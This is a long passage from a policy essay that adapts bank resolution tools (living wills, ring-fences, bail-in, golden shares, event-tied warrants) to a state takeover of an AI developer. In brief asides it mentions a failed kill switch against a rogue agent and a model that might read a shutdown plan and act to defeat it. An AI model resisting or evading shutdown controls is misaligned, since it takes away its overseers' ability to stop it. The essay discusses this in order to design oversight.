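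Banks and authorities also have different incentives. A bank has little reason to conclude that it is too complicated to fail safely, since the remedy might be to sell part of itself. This may be why the banks identified so few structural changes in 2013. An authority has no such stake, but it might write a vague plan to keep its options open, and it faces no penalty like the one imposed on Wells Fargo. The best argument for making the firm write the plan is that its managers then have to think about failure while they are still deciding how to build the business. The Federal Reserve and FDIC said in 2016 that the process works largely in this way. Suska concedes that living wills will not end "too big to fail" but defends them for more modest benefits of this kind.

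Secrecy is one reason to have the authority write the plan. American banks write their own, so their managers know everything in it, while the public sees only a short section. An authority that writes the plan can keep some of it from the managers, such as which competitors it would approach as buyers. With a bank this is mainly a commercial precaution, but it would matter much more with a company whose managers might try to obstruct a takeover.

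### Gould's objections

In January 2026 Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, attacked the whole practice of writing living wills. He supervises national banks, sits on the FDIC's board and used to help write these plans professionally. In a speech published as *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026), he said that Congress had written one subsection of one law and that "an industry was created" out of it. He said whole divisions at banks and regulators, along with consultants and lawyers, justify their jobs by producing and reviewing plans.

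Besides the section 165(d) plans, the FDIC has since 2011 required large insured banks to explain how it should resolve them as their receiver. Gould would abolish this requirement, which he thinks has no clear basis in law. His best argument is that the bank is the wrong party to write this plan. It makes sense for a holding company to plan for an ordinary bankruptcy, because its managers would prepare the filing and propose a plan to the court. In a receivership, however, the FDIC takes control at once, so requiring the bank to plan for one gives the bank the agency's central task.

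Gould also thinks the plans are of little use in a crisis. He describes them as a compliance exercise, too long for anyone dealing with a failing bank to consult, and notes that neither Credit Suisse nor Silicon Valley Bank followed its plan in 2023. He sharply criticizes the early reviews, in which the agencies added requirements a few months before the 2013 deadline, told banks to skip 2014, and then failed more than half of the largest banks in 2016 on expectations they had never published. He argues that much of what the agencies called guidance was in practice binding, because they could eventually break up a bank that ignored it.

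Gould is less convincing on cost. He cites an estimate by Michael Ohlrogge, a law professor, that new inefficiencies in how the FDIC resolves banks have cost $41 billion over fifteen years. Gould worries that planning contributed to this, but he gives no evidence that it did. Despite his strong rhetoric, he would keep the section 165(d) plans, ask for one every five to ten years, and either withdraw the guidance or turn it into proper rules. The FDIC would use the time saved to improve its own abilities, such as running better auctions of failed banks.

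The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, had made a similar case the previous summer. Its paper by Edgens, *Bank resolution planning should promote preparedness, not paperwork*, proposes dropping the "credible" verdict, because it makes everyone concentrate on the grade, and giving banks a specific list of things they must be able to do. The institute's members pay for the plans, but Edgens also relies on the FDIC's inspector general, who found in 2024 that the agency was not ready enough to resolve large regional banks. She suggests that the FDIC had collected too much information before Silicon Valley Bank failed. The FDIC says in a rule reproduced by FR Tracker that it lacked important information for finding a buyer. Both could be right if the plans were long but left out what a buyer needed to know.

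The Financial Stability Board, which sets the international standard, still supports planning. Patomak's *Resolution Planning Faces Regulatory Uncertainty*, by a consultancy that advises banks on these plans, contrasts Gould's speech with the Board's annual report of the same month. In that report, the Board gives priority to putting existing standards into practice, especially funding a bank during resolution and carrying out a bail-in across borders. Both sides want authorities to be able to carry out a resolution, but they differ on whether regular planning by banks helps. The agencies published clean results in May 2026, and ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback* (2026) reported that Gould abstained from the vote to release the letters and called the process "seriously flawed".

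### What AI developers have instead

An AI developer's closest equivalent to a living will is the safety framework that contains its capability thresholds. The developer writes this framework and can change it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, revised its safety commitments in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the new version relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports. A pause by one careful company might hand the lead to a less careful one, which is a serious argument for the change. But a government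 can't base a takeover plan on a promise that the company may withdraw when keeping it becomes a disadvantage. Banks are barred from counting on government support in their living wills, and they can't remove that rule themselves.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that the frameworks concentrate on preventing harm, through tests and limits on release, and neglect how developers, governments and others would respond together if prevention failed. He proposes a public registry of crisis scenarios, where developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do in a given scenario, what would make them do it and what resources they had set aside. A company that failed to act as promised could forfeit a bond. The MEWRS proposal for AI firms also includes a form of living will. Mengesha's version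 has an advantage because the government must file a plan too, which would expose cases where a developer expects help that no agency intends to give.

Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have privately worked through scenarios in which a rogue AI damages power, water, banking or telecommunications, according to an Axios report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company holds "preparedness exercises" and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. The planning reportedly includes how to educate Congress after a major incident, when lawmakers might try to slow or shut down AI development.

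This account is second-hand and gives little detail about what the companies would actually do. The exercises may well help the companies' managers respond faster in an emergency, but an official taking over a developer would need written procedures for shutting down its systems and containing its models, which a private rehearsal does not provide.

### What an AI living will would contain

No bank rule covers the following parts, which adapt the bank model to an AI developer. The middle column lists facts that only the developer has, and the right-hand column lists decisions that depend on public powers, public money or secret intelligence.

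| Part of the plan | What the developer would write | What the state would write |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Where every known copy is, including backups and copies on rented servers, and who holds the keys | Which secure site would receive the weights, and who may order their deletion |
| Computing | Which data centres and contracts the model runs on, and which contracts a change of control would end | Who would pay the bills, and what officials would do if a supplier refused to cooperate |
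| Customers | Which customers an outage would harm, and how soon | Which services must continue, given what else the country depends on |
| Shutdown | The steps for stopping training, cutting the model off from outside systems and switching it off, with the time each takes | When to order each step, and who warns hospitals, utilities and foreign governments |
| People | Which jobs are essential for running and securing the model | Who would replace the people who resign |
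| Known dangers | Test results, unsolved faults and past incidents | Intelligence about who is trying to steal or misuse the model |

The European division of labour suits a state takeover of an AI developer better than the American one. Such a takeover would resemble an FDIC receivership, in which managers lose control at once, much more than a bankruptcy that they run themselves. By Gould's reasoning, the state should therefore write its own takeover plan. It would still need information from the developer, and the American regime offers a way to get it. If a developer's submission was false or incomplete, the regulator could forbid the developer to begin a larger training run or release a new model until it corrected the faults, much as regulators stopped Wells Fargo from expanding. The regulator would have to publish its criteria before the first review, which the American agencies failed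 to do.

The law should also forbid convenient assumptions, just as the bank rule forbids banks to assume government support. A developer should not assume that its researchers will stay, that nobody has stolen the weights, or that its shutdown controls will work. Tom's Hardware mentions a startup that had to pause testing after a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. A plan that depends on one control should cover what happens if that control fails.

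Publishing much of this would be dangerous. A list of every copy of the weights would be very useful to a thief, so the public section would have to be shorter than a bank's, perhaps limited to what customers should expect in an outage. Developers also use their own models for much of their internal work, which creates a risk that banks do not have, because a model that could read the shutdown plan might, in the worst case, act to defeat it. The state's part should therefore never be stored on the developer's systems, and the developer should keep its own part away from its models and their training data.

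Facts about weights and computing can change in a week, so a filing every two years would be far too slow for them. The developer could keep them in a short register and update it whenever it trained a new model or moved one to a different data centre, much as a bank must give notice after a merger. The state's decisions about money, command and secure sites would change less often. Officials could review them every year or two, and immediately if the register showed something the plan had not allowed for, such as a copy of the weights in another country.

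## Which part of a corporate group is taken over

Officials have to decide which legal entity to take over, and they can't do so just from a list of where a company keeps its models and servers. Large banks and technology firms are groups, in which a parent, or holding company, owns the subsidiaries that employ staff, sign contracts and hold assets. The choice matters because trouble in one entity can spread to the others, as it did through the guarantees Lehman's parent had given for its subsidiaries' trades.

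### Single point of entry

In December 2013 the FDIC published its preferred strategy, single point of entry, in *Resolution of Systemically Important Financial Institutions*. Under this strategy, the agency becomes receiver of only the top American holding company. The subsidiaries stay open, so the bank goes on taking deposits and the broker goes on trading.

The FDIC chose to take over the parent because of how American groups are structured. A critical operation may run through several subsidiaries in different countries. The subsidiaries share money and support staff, so closing one could cause the others to fail. The parent raises equity from investors and passes it to the subsidiaries, and its main assets are its shares in them and its loans to them. It can therefore fail without customers losing a service.

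The FDIC first charters a bridge company and appoints its directors from candidates it has already screened. It then moves the parent's assets to the bridge, along with what the parent owes to essential suppliers and, probably, its secured debts. The parent's shares and most of its unsecured debt stay behind in the receivership. The bridge has the same assets as the old parent but much less debt, so private lenders should be willing to lend to it. If they are not, the FDIC can provide Treasury money, initially up to 10 percent of the group's total assets.

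If a subsidiary loses money, the parent's resources restore its capital, and the parent's investors bear the loss. The FDIC illustrates this with an invented company, ABC Universal Holdings, which loses up to $155 billion. Shareholders lose their entire $128 billion, and holders of subordinated debt, which ranks below other debt, lose all $15 billion they were owed. The last $12 billion falls on unsecured creditors, who were owed $120 billion. For the remaining $108 billion, they receive $100 billion of shares in a new company and $8 billion of its debt. They also get warrants or similar rights, which gain value if the experts have valued the company too low. The FDIC expected to complete such an exchange within six to nine months.

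The strategy requires a parent company that runs few operations itself and has enough equity and long-term debt to absorb the whole group's losses. In 2013 American regulators were still discussing how much debt to require. If the parent's resources ran out, the FDIC would have to put the worst-hit subsidiaries into receivership too, which the strategy is meant to avoid.

The FDIC acknowledged several objections. Because the parent's investors take losses first, people who lend to a subsidiary, including depositors with more than the insured amount, may expect full repayment. This could let a large group borrow more cheaply than a small bank. The FDIC replied that the protection would come from private investors and that nobody should count on it. The Treasury loans could also look like a bailout, but they must be fully secured and cannot serve as capital. A harder problem is that foreign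 regulators might seize the subsidiaries in their own countries. The FDIC could only try to prevent this through agreements made beforehand.

Single point of entry also leaves the operating businesses much as they were. In the first days, most of the same people do the same work under a new parent, though the bridge company has to investigate why the group failed and plan to shrink, sell or split up parts of it.

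### Multiple point of entry

The alternative, called multiple point of entry, is to resolve several companies in a group separately, usually with a different national authority in charge of each. The standard examples are HSBC and the Spanish banks Santander and BBVA. Their foreign subsidiaries raise much of their own funding locally, so one can fail or change hands while the others keep operating.

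This approach needs separable subsidiaries. Each must have its own capital and funding, and be able to keep its computer systems and payments working without the rest of the group. As a result, a subsidiary with spare cash can't easily help one that is short of it, and the group pays for some services twice. The FDIC also doubted that separate subsidiaries would remove every connection between them or the need for foreign authorities to cooperate. But it noted that strong, independent subsidiaries could also help under single point of entry, because they would be more likely to stay open while their parent was in receivership.

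### The British ring-fence

Britain required large banks to separate everyday banking from investment banking within the same group. The Independent Commission on Banking, chaired by the economist Sir John Vickers, recommended this in September 2011. Parliament passed the law in 2013, and banks had six years to comply, according to HM Treasury's *Ring-fencing reforms* (2022). The rules took full effect on 1 January 2019 and covered banks with more than £25 billion of deposits from individuals and small businesses.

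The ring-fenced bank must hold those deposits and provide the services attached to them, which are paying in, withdrawals, payments and overdrafts. It may also offer mortgages and ordinary business loans, which make up most of its assets. With some exceptions, it may not trade investments on its own account or lend to other financial institutions. Most derivatives and securities trading therefore takes place in a separate bank outside the ring fence, often owned by the same parent company.

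The ring-fenced bank may deal with the rest of its group only on the terms it would give a stranger, and it must be able to operate without the group. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, describes the limits on shared services in its consultation *CP10/26* (2026). A ring-fenced bank may not regularly receive operational services from companies outside the fence, except from a company set up solely to provide services to the group. Banks complained that they could not share property managers across the fence and that junior lawyers could not work on both sides.

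The commission expected its whole package, which included higher capital requirements, to cost British banks £4 billion to £7 billion a year before tax (ForexLive, 2011). In a later official assessment, summarised by RegTech Intelligence, the forecast annual cost to banks was up to £4.4 billion, of which only £530 million was operational, plus up to £3 billion to make the change. Most of the expected cost came from more expensive funding. According to Madigan in *ICB report*, Vickers argued that this benefited the economy because it returned risk from taxpayers to investors.

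The RFPT Review (2022), by an independent panel led by Keith Skeoch, found that ring-fencing had made large retail banks more resilient and easier to supervise, but that the fence no longer matched the services the country needed to protect. Regulators had come to regard many more services as critical than Vickers had, including trade finance, derivatives and the safekeeping of securities, and banks often provided these from outside the fence. The Bank of England told the panel that insolvency would probably not be a credible option for a bank that provided them there. The original option of saving the retail bank and leaving the rest to a liquidator was therefore not realistic.

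In a real failure, the Bank of England would probably enter at the holding company and might suspend parts of the ring-fence so that it could move capital and cash to whichever side needed them. The RFPT Review credited the resolution regime, not ring-fencing, with reducing the expectation of bailouts. The Bank of England estimated that this expectation was worth about £45 billion to bank shareholders in 2010 and less than £5 billion by the end of 2016, two years before ring-fencing took full effect. The panel saw a narrower benefit in ring-fencing, which is that buyers might be more willing to take on a retail bank free of the bad assets if the trouble began outside the fence. This benefit is limited because a bank can easily fail on both sides of the fence at once.

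The government has since loosened the regime. In February 2025 it raised the deposit threshold to £35 billion and exempted retail-focused banks that do little trading. HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026), published in May, lists five groups that still have ring-fenced banks: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander. It proposes letting these banks do some business the fence now forbids, up to 10 percent of their assets weighted for credit risk. A July consultation, also titled *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026), sets out the details, with final legislation expected in 2027.

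On the same day, the PRA proposed to delete its restrictions on shared services. It argued that newer rules, which require critical services to continue through a resolution, give enough protection without a near-total ban. Linklaters' legal note *PRA Proposes Deletion of Shared Services Rules* calls this the most operationally significant reform since the regime began. However, the government rejected one request from some banks, which wanted to lend cheap retail funding from the ring-fenced bank to the rest of the group without holding capital against the risk. HM Treasury concluded that this would make the two parts of the group financially dependent on each other. Britain is therefore relaxing operational separation while keeping most of the financial separation.

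An AI ring-fence would need the opposite priorities. If Alphabet's AI unit lost money, Alphabet could probably cover the losses, and the public would have little reason to object. Officials would care much more about whether they could control the unit's models, servers and staff without running the rest of Alphabet.

### Where the AI sits in each group

Single point of entry would suit an AI developer that has run out of money but whose services should continue. After a serious safety failure, or when a model is too dangerous for private control, the AI laboratory's operations have to change. Replacing the parent would not change them unless the new parent then intervened in the laboratory.

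The six groups below differ in what officials would acquire at each level.

| Group | What entry at the top would also capture | What entry at the AI unit would leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, with Google DeepMind | Search, YouTube, Android, advertising and the cloud business | Google's chips and data centres, data from its products, and engineers who build the models into them |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and their advertising | Data centres and the social networks' data |
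| Microsoft | Windows, Office, the Azure cloud and a stake in OpenAI | Azure and the staff and data of the other products |
| SpaceX, with xAI | Rockets, satellites and government launch contracts | SpaceX's money and anything that has moved from xAI to the rest of the group |
| OpenAI | The foundation's charitable assets and programmes | Data centres that belong to suppliers or joint ventures |
| Anthropic | Little except the trust's power to choose directors | Rented chips and cloud services |

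Google DeepMind is the clearest example of an AI unit inside a much larger business. Google formed it in 2023 by combining its own AI researchers with DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a Vanderbilt University policy paper, notes that Google makes its own chips, runs a large cloud business and controls markets such as search, where it uses its models. Taking over Alphabet, Google's parent company, would secure all of this, but it would also put a government in charge of the search engine and video site that much of the public relies on for news. Taking over Meta would give a government several of the world's largest social networks. Many people, and possibly a court, would suspect that the real purpose was to control speech.

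Taking over a company lower in the group may be legally impossible. Meta's and Microsoft's AI units appear to be internal divisions, not separate companies, so there may be no legal entity for a receiver to take over. Even where a subsidiary carries the AI unit's name, another company in the group may employ the researchers or own the servers. American public companies list their significant subsidiaries in annual reports, but these lists don't generally show which one owns the model weights. Under Title II, the FDIC can move assets to a bridge company only after it becomes receiver of the company that owns them. For these groups, an AI law would need a power to transfer named weights, equipment, contracts and records without taking over their owner.

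xAI should be easier to separate because it was a company in its own right, with its own investors and data centres, until SpaceX merged with it in early 2026. But entry at SpaceX would make the government responsible for a company that launches its satellites and astronauts. Entry at xAI would avoid this as long as the old boundary still holds. It will probably weaken as the two businesses share more staff and contracts, and Ramzanali notes that SpaceX expects to build data centres in space, which would tie them together physically.

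OpenAI and Anthropic do little besides AI, but their governance is unusual. Since OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its business has belonged to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns part of it and appoints its board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, holds special shares that let it elect a majority of the directors.

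Unlike the clean parent of a bank, the foundation and the trust control the choice of directors but do not raise debt that could absorb the company's losses. A receiver who took over the trust could appoint new directors, but they would still owe duties to shareholders and have to run the company under its existing contracts. For a takeover on safety grounds, the state would do better to take over the corporation itself, which most likely employs the researchers and holds the customer contracts and the rights to the weights. The law would also have to suspend the foundation's or trust's right to appoint directors, because that body could otherwise try to replace the government's managers with its own.

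Taking over either corporation would still leave most of the computing with other companies. Ramzanali points out that chip and cloud companies are among the largest investors in OpenAI and Anthropic. If the state wiped out the shareholders, it would impose losses on the same companies it needed to keep the servers running, a problem that rarely arises in a bank takeover. In a takeover on safety grounds, the developer may be solvent, so the state could take control without cancelling the suppliers' shares.

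### Separating algorithms from data centres

Ramzanali proposes dividing these groups long before any takeover. His *After the AI Crash* offers Congress a programme in case the AI investment boom collapses. He models one part of it on the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated commercial from investment banking and forced J. P. Morgan & Co. to split in two. His version would bar companies that develop AI models, or software that uses them, from owning the physical infrastructure behind them, including data centres, cloud computing, chip design and manufacturing, and energy generation.

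The effects would be drastic. Alphabet would have to sell Google Cloud and its chip and data centre divisions. Microsoft would have to spin out Azure, and Amazon would have to separate its cloud business from its retail business. OpenAI would have to leave joint ventures such as Stargate and sell its stakes in the chip designer AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. Nvidia would have to give up its investments in AI developers. SpaceX would have to undo its merger with xAI or abandon its plans for data centres in space.

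Ramzanali's argument is mainly financial. When a cloud company owns part of an AI developer, he says, it has a reason to subsidise the developer, whose spending then makes demand for data centres look stronger than it is. Independent suppliers would judge more carefully whether the developer could pay, and the developer would have to persuade outside investors. He also credits the start of the modern software industry to IBM's decision in 1969, under pressure from antitrust suits, to sell software separately from its computers.

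Bear Stearns and Lehman were already independent investment banks, yet their failures spread through loans and trades with other firms. This weakens the claim, which Ramzanali reports, that a strong Glass-Steagall Act would have prevented or softened the 2008 crisis. An AI developer that rented all its computing would likewise owe its suppliers large sums under long contracts, so its failure could still hurt them. Separating developers from their suppliers would end shared ownership but leave these debts in place. It could also slow technical progress where chip designers and model developers work closely together, as they do at Google.

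For a state planning a takeover, the larger problem is where the proposal would split companies. Ramzanali would keep models and applications together because he thinks they are still developing too quickly to separate. Alphabet would lose its data centres but keep both Search and Google DeepMind. A state that took over the parent company would therefore still acquire the search engine, but no longer the data centres. The proposal might make a financial crash less likely, but it would make a takeover of Alphabet harder in one respect and no more precise.

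### Whether a fenced AI unit could still work

A ring-fence for takeovers would have to separate the models from the group's other products. The ring-fenced part would include the weights, the training code, the software that runs the models, and the research, safety and security staff. Search, phones, social networks and the general cloud business would stay outside. These products could still use the models, but only by sending requests, as outside customers do. They could not keep copies of the weights, because a copy on a product team's server would stay with the old owners after the takeover.

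The unit would need computing from outside the ring-fence, but Ramzanali's proposal shows that it could still operate. He would let developers buy computing from cloud companies like any other customer, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do. Google DeepMind could keep using Google's chips under contract. It would have to move its software to different chips only if that contract ended, which could take months and might make its models slower or more expensive to run.

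The current British rule would be too strict for this because it would stop the unit from using a sister company's cloud. The group could instead put its data centres in a service company that supplied both sides, which the British rule allows. The continuity rules that the PRA prefers would also let the sister company supply the unit directly, under a contract written to survive a takeover. Those rules require a company that provides critical services within its group to have access to liquid funds equal to at least one-sixth of its annual overheads. A computing company with annual overheads of $12 billion would need $2 billion, which would cover about two months, long enough to arrange payment but probably not to build a replacement.

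Training and serving would need different guarantees. The unit needs a steady supply of chips to serve an existing model, and customers notice quickly if service stops. Training a new frontier model requires a very large cluster for weeks or months, and the money to pay for it. After a safety failure the state would probably want to pause training, so the fence could guarantee only enough computing to serve the current models, test them and investigate what went wrong. If the government also wanted the unit to keep up with competitors, the unit would need a much larger supply agreement or public money, because the former parent would have little reason to finance a laboratory it no longer controlled.

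Data raises a similar problem. The unit can keep a copy of the data it has already used, but new search queries and social media posts would still go to the group's other businesses, and privacy law might prevent them from sharing these with the unit. The unit could keep serving its current models without this data for some time, but future models might be worse, especially if they were meant for the group's own products.

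The Skeoch panel's findings suggest two limits. First, the general cloud business outside the fence would also be critical, since hospitals, banks and government departments run their systems on it. Officials who took over the AI unit could not let the rest of the group collapse, and in an emergency they might have to move chips across the fence in either direction. Second, the panel found little benefit in fencing banks that had no investment banking to keep out. By the same reasoning, a fence would do little for Anthropic. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX would benefit most from a fence, though they would also find it the most expensive.

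AI developers would need time to comply, but their corporate structures change quickly. British banks had six years to build their ring-fences, while xAI merged with the social network X and then with SpaceX within a year. The law should list what must be inside the ring-fence, because a law that named today's subsidiaries would soon be out of date. It should also require a group to show before any merger that its AI unit would still have everything on that list afterwards.

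## Bail-in, golden shares and other control rights set up in advance

A ring-fence determines which part of a company the state would take over, but the law must also specify how the current owners lose control. Banks arrange part of this in advance by selling bonds that the resolution authority can cancel or convert into shares if the bank fails.

### Bail-in in numbers

Suppose a bank has assets of 100. It owes 82 to depositors, suppliers and other ordinary creditors, and 12 to investors who hold bail-in bonds. The remaining 6 is equity, which belongs to the shareholders. The bank then loses 10 on bad loans.

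| | Before the loss | After the loss | After bail-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Deposits and other liabilities | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| Bail-in bonds | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Equity | 6 | −4 | 8 |

The shareholders lose their 6, and the bondholders bear the other 4. The authority converts the remaining 8 of bonds into shares, so the bank reopens with equity worth 8.9 percent of its assets. The depositors lose nothing. But bail-in raises no cash, so a bank facing a run still needs a lender.

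As in the FDIC's invented example, losses fall first on shareholders, then on subordinated debt, then on senior debt. Here, a loss of more than 18 would use up the equity and the bonds and reach ordinary creditors. Insured deposits and fully secured loans stay protected.

The authority must also leave no creditor worse off than in an ordinary liquidation. If a liquidator could have sold the assets for 87, the bondholders would have received 5 after the creditors ranking above them were paid 82. If their new shares turn out to be worth only 3, they can claim the missing 2, which in the European Union comes from a fund that banks pay into. The rule usually costs little, because a liquidator selling in a hurry would have left the bondholders with nothing.

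Bail-in works only if the bank has enough bonds of the right kind when it fails. In November 2015 the Financial Stability Board (2015) set minimums for the total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC) of the world's most important banks. TLAC counts equity and debt available for bail-in. From 2019 it had to equal at least 16 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets, where safer assets count for less, and at least 6 percent of its leverage exposure, which ignores differences in risk. In 2022 the minimums rose to 18 and 6.75 percent. Banks based in emerging economies had until 2025 to meet the first minimums and until 2028 to meet the second.

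If the bank in the example had risk-weighted assets of 50 and a leverage exposure of 100, it would need 9 under the first test and 6.75 under the second. It has 18, which meets both. The European Union's version, the minimum requirement for own funds and eligible liabilities (MREL), covers many more banks, and resolution authorities set it separately for each one.

The Board's impact studies estimated that TLAC would raise the average borrower's interest rate by 0.022 to 0.032 percentage points. They put the benefit at 0.15 to 0.20 percent of GDP a year, mostly from fewer and cheaper crises. The benefit is much harder to estimate than the rise in interest rates.

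Contingent convertible bonds, or CoCos, are supposed to work earlier. They convert into shares, or lose their value, when the bank's main capital ratio falls below a level written into the contract. EU law requires a trigger of at least 5.125 percent of risk-weighted assets for CoCos that count as capital, and many British and Swiss banks have used 7 percent. The ratio of the bank in the example starts at 12 percent, so a loss of 2.5 would bring it down to 7 percent. If 2 of the bank's 12 in bonds were CoCos, converting them would raise the ratio to 11 percent while the bank was still open.

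Converting a CoCo gives a weak bank new capital, but the old shareholders keep part of the company and the same managers usually stay in charge. Many CoCos can also be triggered by a decision by the authorities. Holders of Credit Suisse's CoCos lost their money this way in 2023, while the bank's capital ratio was still well above the numerical trigger.

### Why a solvent developer needs something else

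In a bank failure, bail-in both absorbs losses and transfers ownership. Shareholders lose the company because the losses have already made their shares worthless. After a serious safety failure at a profitable AI developer, there may be no losses to absorb, and the state would want only the change of control.

OpenAI shows how expensive that could be. In October 2026 it was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (2026). If the state cancelled OpenAI's shares, the rule about liquidation would work against the state, because the owners of a healthy company could expect to sell it for close to its full value. A grave accident would lower the price, but the state might still owe hundreds of billions of dollars.

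Convertible bonds would not solve this. If $10 billion of bonds converted at a fair price, their holders would get less than 1 percent of a company worth $1.4 trillion. To get half the votes this way, investors would need bonds worth as much as all the existing shares. A state that wants control without paying for the whole company has to separate the right to make certain decisions from the right to the profits.

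### Golden shares

A golden share gives its holder, usually a government, a veto or other special rights over specific decisions, and typically carries little or no claim on profits.

The United States rarely uses golden shares, and a former Justice Department official told S&P Global that it was not normal for the government to get shares in companies it reviews. But in 2025 the government obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, buy it. According to PublicSource, the share lets the President appoint an independent director and veto specific decisions. Nippon needs the President's consent to cut its promised investment, change U.S. Steel's name or headquarters, close or idle plants, or move production or jobs abroad. That September, U.S. Steel reportedly dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after the administration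 threatened to use the veto.

The terms are unusual in giving power to a named individual. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* reports that the company's charter requires the consent of Donald Trump, or someone he names, while he is President, and the consent of federal agencies after he leaves office. In a November 2025 letter to the company, Trump (2025) wrote that he held the share and put a Commerce Department official in charge of monitoring compliance. Nippon wanted the powers to end after three or four years, but The Daily Upside reports that the administration insisted on making them permanent.

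From the 1980s, European governments kept golden shares in many of the companies they privatised, such as oil producers and airports. From 2002, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a series of them because they discouraged investors from other member states and so restricted the free movement of capital.

One of these golden shares let the French government stop an investor's stake in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine from rising above certain limits, and block the sale of some subsidiaries. The court accepted that France had a legitimate interest in its oil supply, but ruled against the share because the decree did not say on what grounds ministers could refuse, so investors could not tell when they might be blocked. In 2003 the court also ruled against Britain's golden share in the airport company BAA. Britain argued that the powers were ordinary company law because they were in BAA's articles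 of association, but the court held that they were still state restrictions on investment.

Belgium won its case over golden shares in two gas companies, which let a minister oppose the sale of pipelines and other strategic assets, and some management decisions that threatened the gas supply. The companies could act without prior approval. The minister had to object within a fixed period and give reasons, and a court could review the objection. If France wanted a veto over a developer such as Mistral, it would do well to copy these terms. They also make sense for countries outside the EU, because officials can use a vague veto to bargain for things unrelated to its purpose.

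### Warrants tied to an event

The U.S. Steel share is always in force, but the American government's agreement with the chipmaker Intel, also from 2025, includes a right that the government can use only if a specific event occurs.

Under the terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the securities regulator, the government agreed to pay Intel about $8.9 billion, largely by converting promised grants, for up to 433 million shares. It also got warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, for another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. The warrants expire after five years, and the government can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 percent.

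These warrants make a sale of the foundry expensive for Intel's other shareholders, because the government could then buy new shares below their market price. They do not give the government control of the foundry. The government must generally vote as Intel's board recommends, with exceptions for matters such as a breach of the agreement, and Intel (2025) announced that the government would have no seat on the board and no special right to information.

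The cost depends on Intel's share price. At $25 a share, the warrants would be worth about $1.2 billion. By July 2026 Trump was claiming that the government's stake had grown to more than $60 billion, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. If he meant the 433 million shares, that implies a price of about $138, and the warrants would be worth roughly $28 billion. The rise in the share price alone would have made the deterrent more than twenty times stronger, without anyone deciding to strengthen it.

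Warrants also work only when the company can choose whether the event happens. Intel can decide to keep its foundry, and an AI developer could decide not to sell its laboratory or move its model weights abroad, so a similar penalty might deter either move. But the developer may not know that a training run will produce a dangerous capability until the run is over, and by then a penalty would not help contain the model.

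Intel warned its shareholders that Congress or the courts might find the deal unauthorised. It added that enforcing a contract against the government is uncertain, and that the Commerce Department can change the terms to comply with new federal law. A statute would be a safer basis for control rights over AI developers than a series of such agreements, particularly since a developer that needs no public money has little reason to sign one.

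### Control rights that AI developers already have

The bodies that choose the directors of OpenAI and Anthropic already have something like a golden share. Under an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the OpenAI Foundation holds Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. Before accepting OpenAI's reorganisation, the Delaware attorney general insisted that the Foundation have these powers (Delaware News, 2025).

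She also secured a veto over products that is strong on paper. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may not consider the shareholders' financial interests.

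It is unclear whether the foundation would use this power against the company. Transformer noted that the two boards were almost identical at the time of the reorganisation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported OpenAI's promise that within a year at least two of the foundation's directors would not also sit on the company's board. In the same article, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the reorganisation, wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI's first report under the new arrangement was due soon. The lack of a public confrontation proves little, since a committee could do much in private, but directors who sit on both boards would have to overrule decisions they had helped make at the company.

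Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is closer to an event-linked right. In 2023, the company said the trust would be able to elect more directors as time passed and the company raised more money, until they were a majority. Anyone with access to the accounts can check these milestones. The trustees have no financial stake, which makes them more independent than OpenAI's overlapping directors. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement, so the trust might lose its authority in the kind of dispute Anthropic created it for.

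Private investors have also tied contracts to capability. According to a report titled *Bloomberg* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, $35 billion of Amazon's planned investment in OpenAI depends on either a stock market listing or the creation of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do. Everyone can see when a company lists its shares, but people disagree about what would count as artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft dealt with a similar problem by having an independent panel of experts verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence. A public control right would need a comparable arrangement, but someone other than the developer would also have to be able to call the panel.

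### Government stakes in 2026

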